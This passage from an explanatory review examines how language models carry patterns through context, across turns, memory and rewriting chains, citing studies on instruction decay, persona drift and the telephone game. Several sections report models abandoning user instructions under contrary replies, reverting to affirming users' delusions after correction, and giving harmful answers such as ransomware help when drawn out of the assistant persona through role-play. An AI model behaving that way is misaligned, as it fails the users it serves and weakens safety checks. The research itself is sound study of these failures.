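Each reply adds the same amount of evidence, but the first two appear to have almost no effect and the next three produce nearly all of the change. The switch is even more abrupt if the software always picks the most probable token, as it did in the main experiment. For a one-word reply, the model then never continues the pattern when the probability of doing so is 0.18, and always continues it when the probability is 0.82.

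Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a similar equation in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make various statements. Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 others, with answers already filled in to suit a certain character, such as somebody who believes that life has no meaning. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so the model couldn't do well by repeating one word.

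The probability of a matching answer rose along an S-shaped curve. However, later examples counted for less than earlier ones, so Bigelow and colleagues used

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

where γ sets the weight of the examples and α determines how quickly it diminishes. The model is as likely as not to match the character when

N = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

If α is 0, this is the simpler equation. If α is 0.5, N^(1 − α) is the square root of N. With b still at −6 and γ at 1.5, the switch then comes after 16 examples instead of four. The change is also much more gradual, with a probability of 0.18 after nine examples and 0.82 after 25.

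To test whether b can change independently of the examples, Bigelow and colleagues added a vector for the character to the model's internal state, much as other researchers have done with function vectors. This should raise or lower the log-odds by a constant, making the switch happen earlier or later. The switch moved as expected, and the predicted switching points correlated with the actual ones at 0.97. The equation had been fitted to the same sets of questions with other strengths of the vector, so the result shows that it describes these curves well, but predicting the switch for a new behaviour would be much harder.

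No instruction opposed the characters in that experiment, and the starting value came from the model's training. Applying the equation to an instruction requires assuming that the instruction lowers b. This is plausible, but Camassa and Shiller did not test it. On this assumption, training that favours one sentence would also move b, and Claude Opus 4.6 would need many more contrary replies to abandon "The earth is round" than "The earth is flat".

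GPT-5.2's results on the tasks show why one should fit such a curve to each condition separately. The model averaged only 57%, yet its rate didn't fall to half until there were 43 contrary replies, so it must have declined slowly. Mixing conditions could explain the slow decline, if GPT-5.2 followed some instructions at almost any length and others hardly ever. Consistent with this, its rates on the two tasks about liking and disliking helpfulness differed by 48 points.

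The equation also doesn't specify what the examples are evidence for. The curve would be S-shaped if the model inferred an instruction or a kind of speaker from them, but it could also be S-shaped if the model only copied and each repetition made the copied word more likely.

### Distance from the instruction

More contrary replies also put more text between the instruction and the final question. A model might abandon the instruction because an instruction that far back has less influence.

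Studies disagree on whether models follow constraints less well as a conversation gets longer. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated long conversations using constraints from real ones, and found that models followed even a single constraint less well as the conversation grew, with drops of more than 11%. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports no effect of length between 4 and 10 user turns. The success rate rose by 0.53 points per turn, with a standard error of 0.46, and didn't decline consistently with the number of turns since the user had stated a constraint. That test can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of distance, because the distance to the first constraint always equals the length of the conversation.

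Distance is therefore a poor explanation for the early switches. Nine of the 13 models abandoned the fixed-output instruction after at most three contrary replies, when only a few dozen words separated the instruction from the final question. Distance could matter more for the switches that came after 16 or 22 replies, especially in the tasks, where the replies were longer.

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, varied distance and pattern separately. They used 28 rules that a program can check, such as starting each response with "Indeed" or never using the letter "y". They filled conversations of 10, 25 or 50 turns with recorded questions and answers, and edited all the answers either to follow the rule or to break it. The user stated the rule in the first message only, in every message or never. These are the percentages of new replies from Llama 3 70B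 that followed the rule, with 280 replies for each figure:

| Recorded replies | Rule stated | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | First message | 83.2 | 82.1 | 77.5 |
| Break the rule | First message | 58.9 | 31.1 | 16.1 |
| Follow the rule | Every message | 91.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Break the rule | Every message | 75.7 | 53.2 | 31.4 |
| Follow the rule | Never | 50.7 | 55.7 | 59.3 |
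| Break the rule | Never | 17.1 | 12.9 | 8.6 |

When the user stated the rule only at the start, compliance fell by 6 points between 10 and 50 turns if the recorded replies followed the rule, and by 43 points if they broke it. The rule was about equally far back in both cases, so most of the larger drop must come from the pattern of rule-breaking replies. Replies that follow a rule also serve as reminders of it, so the 6 points may understate the effect of distance. But the rows with the rule in every message support the same conclusion, because compliance still fell by 44 points when the recorded replies broke the rule, even though there was almost no distance.

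The balance was different in Gemma 2 27B. With the rule in the first message, its compliance fell by 14 points between 10 and 50 turns when the replies followed the rule, and by 12 when they broke it. At both lengths, compliance was 21 to 23 points lower with rule-breaking replies than with rule-following ones. Longer conversations and rule-breaking replies apparently both reduced compliance in this model, but neither increased the other's effect. All four models that Robinette and colleagues tested are now old.

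A model can also break an instruction it can still recall. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) followed two models through conversations about developing ideas, in which the user pressed for changes that made a stated constraint hard to keep. After every turn, the models could still recall the constraint almost perfectly. Yet Gemini Flash-Lite broke it in 42% of runs after the first turn, 79% after the second and 87% after the fifth. GPT-5.4 never broke it in more than 21% of runs. When the user applied no pressure, neither model's rate rose so sharply.

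### The same rules without an instruction

Robinette and colleagues included conversations that never state the rule as a baseline, but these also provide one of the cleanest measurements of whether models carry on a pattern they have only been shown. For the 13 style rules, the original answers almost never complied by chance, since few answers start with "Indeed" or end with "mountain". Llama 3 70B followed the rule in 3.1% of its replies after 50-turn conversations with unedited answers, and in 57.7% after 50-turn conversations with answers edited to follow the rule. The difference was 47 percentage points for Gemma 7B, 23 for Gemma 2 27B and 50 for Llama 3 8B.

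The edited answers came from the same collection as the originals and were only slightly longer, so topic and length can't explain differences this large. The models may have been doing more than continuing a habit, though, because an assistant that ends every answer with "mountain" is so obviously following a rule that a careful reader would guess somebody had set one.

### A user who never objects

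In the conversations that Camassa and Shiller built, a user who wanted "USA" receives "EU" up to 50 times and moves on to the next question each time without objecting. The model could take this silence as a sign that the request no longer matters, as it could with the uncorrected running totals. Hermes-4's reasoning about the French translations comes close to this interpretation.

The user's silence can't be the whole explanation, because rule-breaking replies also lowered compliance when the user repeated the rule in every message and so clearly hadn't dropped it. In these 50-turn conversations, Llama 3 70B's compliance was 31.4% when the earlier replies broke the rule and 85.4% when they followed it.

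Robinette and colleagues also tested what happens when the user reacts. They placed one rule-breaking reply in an otherwise compliant conversation, five turns before the end, and let the model write the next four replies. After any reply that broke the rule, the user either didn't react, repeated the rule, or repeated it and explained what had been wrong. In 50-turn conversations, the final compliance of Gemma 2 27B was 31.8% without a reaction, 76.4% with the rule repeated and 75.7% with the explanation added. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 76.1%, 82.5% and 86.1%. In the two smaller models, adding the explanation changed compliance by less than a point compared with repeating the rule alone.

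Repeating the rule evidently accounted for most of the effect, and an open objection added little. However, this is weak evidence about the effect of a user's silence, because the user had accepted only one bad reply at the start of the test, and because repeating a rule right after someone has broken it is also a kind of objection.

In 50-turn conversations with one planted contrary reply and no reaction to it, Gemma 2 27B followed 1.5% of the rules about style, compared with 59.2% when all the recorded replies complied. That one reply outweighed more than 40 compliant ones, which is a problem for the idea that evidence simply adds up. The model may have repeated the fault in its own next four replies, so recent replies probably count for much more than old ones. In 10-turn conversations, the same planted reply did not visibly reduce compliance, which is hard to explain on any account.

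A direct test would keep the contrary replies and change only the user's reaction to them, from silence to thanks or a complaint of the same length. Another would put the instruction in the last message, after all the "EU" replies, so that it was recent and the user had not let it lapse.

Camassa and Shiller nearly removed the misunderstanding by having the user announce at the start that the first replies would be hardcoded, that this would stop at some point, and that the model should take care to give the instructed answer. They tested this with the "USA" instruction on six models, with some randomness in the replies and 15 trials for each length. On average, the models followed the instruction in 48% of trials with the announcement and 40% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance given how much the six models differed. Gemma 3 12B improved from 14% to 54% and Gemma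 3 27B from 8% to 35%.

With the announcement, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction in 52% of trials, down from 100% without it. The paper attributes this to noise in a small sample, but a drop of 48 percentage points over many lengths of history is too large for that. The announcement may have confused the model by mentioning "EU" as well as "USA". Where the announcement did help, part of the gain could come from stating the instruction more insistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed the instruction in only 11% of trials, up from 7%, so a mistaken idea of what the user wanted is unlikely to be the main reason it failed.

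## Persistence through long conversations, memory and chains of outputs

A behaviour that lasts for 50 turns of one conversation may disappear when the user starts a new one. How long it can last depends first on which text the software keeps and shows to the model again.

### What has to stay in the context

Within one conversation, the original demonstration normally stays in the context. When a conversation becomes too long to process at once, the software has to delete or summarise the oldest turns. A habit can survive this, because every reply that shows it is a new demonstration. If a model has ended each of its last five replies with a book recommendation, deleting the earlier turns doesn't remove the pattern.

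A new session starts without any of those turns. The old conversation did not change the model's weights, so the behaviour returns to its base rate unless the software adds stored text to the new context. A stored note such as "The user is planning a trip to Portugal" preserves nothing of the book recommendations, while "The user likes book recommendations" preserves them as something close to an instruction. The new context would contain a demonstration of the behaviour only if the software copied in the old replies.

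In a chain, each model receives only an instruction and the previous model's output, so a habit can continue only if it is visible in that output. If a model checks its arithmetic while reasoning but passes on only the result, the next model has no check to imitate.

### Drift over fifteen turns

The internal pattern that tracks how far a model is behaving as an assistant makes it possible to follow a long conversation turn by turn. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted it from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged its internal states over the answers:

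assistant axis = average state as the assistant − average state over the roles

A reply's position on this axis shows how closely the model's state resembles its usual one. Another language model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In conversations about coding and writing, the position fell slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range. It fell much further when the user talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed the nature of AI. All three models showed this difference, whichever of three other models played the user.

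A steady fall over 15 turns could mean that the model is imitating its own increasingly unusual replies. To find the cause, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. A message's embedding explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. Requests for a checklist kept the models close to the assistant, while demands to describe their inner experience moved them away.

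The model may have responded largely afresh each time to a user whose messages were becoming more intense. The results fit this better than the idea that each message pushed the model a little further and it stayed there, because the messages should then have predicted its movement well. But the analysis didn't test whether the model's previous position helps predict its current one once the latest message is known. As the researchers note, the messages also depended on the earlier conversation. A simulated user may confide more in a model that has just replied warmly, so some of the influence of earlier replies may be hidden in the user's messages.

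Drift counts as transmission only if the model's earlier replies cause it, rather than the topic. Suppose that after ten turns of therapy-like talk a model mentions feelings of its own in 40% of its replies, compared with 5% in a conversation about code. The topic could explain some or all of that 35-point difference. A test for transmission would keep the user's ten messages but replace the model's earlier replies with neutral ones. If the rate fell only to 38%, the earlier replies would account for 2 points. Changing the topic is another test. When the user asks for help with a spreadsheet, drift caused only by the earlier topic should stop at once, whereas a carried-over habit should last at least a reply or two.

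In another experiment, Lu and colleagues did change the subject between turns. A model first played a role and answered a harmless question, then received a harmful request, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further its first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. However, the instruction to play the role was still in the context, so the model may have been obeying it rather than continuing its own first reply. The role itself also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

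Their method for keeping a model close to the assistant could help to separate the two causes. Activation capping changes the internal state h whenever its position on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and h · v is the position. If τ is 10 and the position is 4, the formula adds 6 units in the direction of the assistant. If the position is 12, it changes nothing. When test requests used a role to obtain harmful answers, capping reduced such answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. To check whether the model's own earlier replies cause the drift, an experimenter could cap its first ten replies, keep the user's messages from an uncapped conversation, and remove the cap for the eleventh. If the model was then as far from the assistant as in the uncapped conversation, its earlier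 replies hadn't caused the drift.

### Corrections that wear off

When somebody corrects a model halfway through a conversation, its earlier replies still push it towards the old behaviour. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested this with simulated users who made delusional claims. The models were DeepSeek V4-Flash, a Qwen model and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, whose version number the post gives as both 5.5 and 4.5.

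To get a model to stop agreeing with a user, Luthra tried telling it in the fourth turn to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and having it assess its own part in the conversation. Each intervention made the model openly contradict the user, but once the user went back to the original claims, the model was agreeing again within a few turns. It criticised the same claims correctly when it received them on their own, so it had the necessary knowledge.

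Luthra's best explanation is that the many earlier replies in which the model agreed outweigh a brief correction. Luthra notes that this is untested. Most interventions involved only the Haiku model, some comparisons had small samples, and the model assessed itself.

The explanation is plausible, and a single reply also soon lost its influence in the chain fitted to refusals. But the model would behave the same way if it reacted mainly to the latest message, contradicting the user when told to be honest and agreeing again when the user resumed. The test with isolated claims can't distinguish between these accounts, because it removed the user's earlier messages along with the model's replies. A better test would replace only the agreeing replies with neutral text. If the model then contradicted the user for longer, its earlier agreement would have been part of the cause.

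In one model, removing the emotional and existential content from the user's messages made no clear difference to how often it agreed. Lu and colleagues did find drift after emotional disclosures, but drift and agreement are different measures, since a model can sound exactly like an assistant while agreeing with something false.

Comparing a model's responses in a long conversation with those in a fresh session shows how the conversation history affects its behaviour. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested five models with a simulated user called Lee, who comes to believe the world is a computer simulation. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, the researchers sent the models a series of worrying messages with no earlier conversation, with some, and with a long one. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly overall. 404 Media reports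 that the safer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as the conversations grew longer.

A long history therefore doesn't always make a model more agreeable. Lee's beliefs become more extreme over time, so a longer history also gives a model more reason for concern. The comparison is a good measure of how a conversation affects safety but a poor measure of transmission, because the user's words change along with the model's.

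### Personality scores and what the model writes

To test whether a model keeps up a character through a conversation, researchers often repeat a questionnaire. The answers can suggest a different trend from the conversation itself. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models playing patients filled in a standard questionnaire about eating disorder symptoms at several points, and the researchers compared the scores with observer ratings of successive parts of the conversation.

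| Model playing the patient | Questionnaire scores | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Rose | Fell |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Rose | Rose in parallel |
| GPT-OSS | Fell slightly | Fell faster |

The patients GPT-5.4 played would seem to be getting worse by one measure and better by the other. With GPT-OSS, the observer ratings started 0.20 points above the questionnaire scores and were 0.12 points below them by the ninth exchange, a fall of 0.32 points relative to the questionnaire. The questionnaire scores were very stable from one conversation to the next, but they were consistently higher than the published scores of the cases the models were playing, especially for the milder cases.

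One likely reason for the disagreement is that a model can answer a questionnaire from the description of its character, which normally stays in the context. Its next remark to an interviewer depends more on what they have just discussed. Similarly, some models could recall a user's constraint while breaking it.

Stable scores across sessions call for the same caution, because a persona that reads the same description before both tests should give similar answers even if nothing has persisted from the first test to the second. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) tested 100 artificial personas twice on a 44-item personality questionnaire, with no event in between. The average change was 0.025 to 0.080 points, depending on the model. Telling the personas about an event in their lives changed the scores more. The study treats the personas' choices in concrete situations as a separate matter, which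 repeatable questionnaire scores don't settle.

Recurring themes in stored text don't by themselves show that a model is carrying them forward. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) is an audit of an AI companion called Lita, whose software was supposed to build up a collection of its self-descriptions. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 used themes that recurred in the collection to draft a self-portrait of Lita and seven statements about its character. The first author revised the statements and checked them against a newer copy, and users of the companion rated how well they matched their experience. Four months later, the audit found that the mechanism for accumulating the descriptions had never run. High ratings from users couldn't have shown that Lita's self-image had built up over time. The themes might have had a high base rate, meaning that the model tends to write them when asked to describe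 such a character, with or without a memory of earlier descriptions.

### Past actions retrieved from memory

Agents often store records of their past tasks and the actions they took. When a new task arrives, the software places the most similar records in the context, where the old actions serve as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied whether agents repeat those actions.

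Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the software retrieved records of earlier tasks: four for the first agent, one for the second and three for the third. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved ones, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following.

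By itself, this correlation is weak evidence. An agent that ignored its memory would also produce similar outputs for similar tasks, because similar stretches of road require similar driving. The researchers also calculated running averages over the whole series of tasks, and two such averages can rise together just because the memory is filling up.

Their comparison of different rules for storing records is more convincing. Each agent began with the same 100 or 180 records under every rule, and the table shows the percentage of tasks it then completed successfully:

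| New records stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Only those that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything made the driving agent 8 points worse than storing nothing new, while storing only correct actions made it 10 points better. The tasks were the same, so the contents of the records must have affected the agent's actions. For the network agent, the differences are small enough to be due to chance, since the standard error of a difference is about 2 points with 1,200 tasks under each rule.

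An agent can retrieve a stored mistake for a similar task, repeat it, and store the result as another record, which makes the next search more likely to find a wrong example. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. Some records are also poor examples even though their tasks look similar. Deleting such records and rarely retrieved ones, and adding new records selectively, raised performance by an average of 10 points compared with storing everything.

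Memory also affects when a habit returns. In a conversation, the latest replies seem to have the most influence. But when a system searches memory by similarity, a record's age does not matter, so a mistake from months ago can reappear when a similar task arrives, even after hundreds of unrelated tasks in which it had no effect.

However, the designers of these agents put the old actions into the context as examples to follow, so the agents were not carrying on a habit unasked. To test for an incidental habit, researchers could store correct solutions with and without a final check.

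### Texts rewritten fifty times

In a chain of outputs, each output is passed on as the next input, as in the game where children whisper a message from one to the next. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 to study how people change what they pass on. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) applied it to six language models, all now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

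The procedure was as follows:

1. They chose 20 texts written by people that differed widely in length, difficulty, emotional tone and toxicity, which here means rude or disrespectful language.
2. A model received one of the texts with an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it.
3. A new instance of the same model received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps.
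4. They ran every chain five times and measured the four properties after each step.

The texts late in a chain often differed significantly from those after the first step, so a test of a single rewriting wouldn't have predicted them. To see how much of the starting text's character survived, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line for each property:

value at the end = I + s × value at the start

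The differences between the starting texts persist in full if the slope s is 1, while the start makes no difference to the expected result if s is 0. The chains then move towards an attractor, a value they approach from many different starting points. The equation leaves this value unchanged, so x = I + s × x, which gives x = I / (1 − s).

Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than restrictive ones, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length. The first result makes sense because a model told to keep the meaning of a text will tend to keep its tone as well. The tone that survives rephrasing is therefore partly a result of the instruction. The instruction to take inspiration leaves the model much freer, so it is the better test of what the model carries on without being told to. Developers also train models to avoid toxic language, which would push outputs towards a similarly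 low level of toxicity whatever the starting text. This is consistent with the stronger attractors for toxicity. Further training could move the attractors or change their strength.

Perez and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 starting texts as a check. They also distinguish their telephone game, where only the context changes, from experiments that train each model on the output of the one before. Such training changes the weights, and unusual content can gradually disappear.

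### Inherited or reached from any start

A property that stays constant throughout a chain looks inherited, but it may be one that the model would have produced from any start. Suppose that a model rewrites a text again and again, and that a researcher counts hedges such as "perhaps" per 1,000 words. In an invented model A, half of any difference from the model's usual level of 4 hedges survives each rewriting. In model B, 95% of it survives:

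- model A: next count = 2 + 0.5 × current count
- model B: next count = 0.2 + 0.95 × current count

Both have an attractor at 4. After four rewritings, chains with different starting texts give these counts:

| Hedges in the starting text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

With the starting text that has 4 hedges, the count doesn't change in either model, so a researcher who used only that text might conclude that both pass hedging on perfectly. In the other two rows, the starting texts differ by 12 hedges. In model A, that gap shrinks to 0.75, so the final count mainly reflects the model's own base rate. In model B, a gap of nearly 10 remains, and most of the hedging in the final text comes from the starting text.

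The result also depends on the length of the chain. After 50 rewritings, model B would keep about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) of the original gap. A line fitted between the starting texts and the fiftieth versions would show a strong attractor, even though each rewriting preserved 95% of the gap. Comparing the chains after every step, as well as at the end, would show how quickly the influence of the starting text fades.
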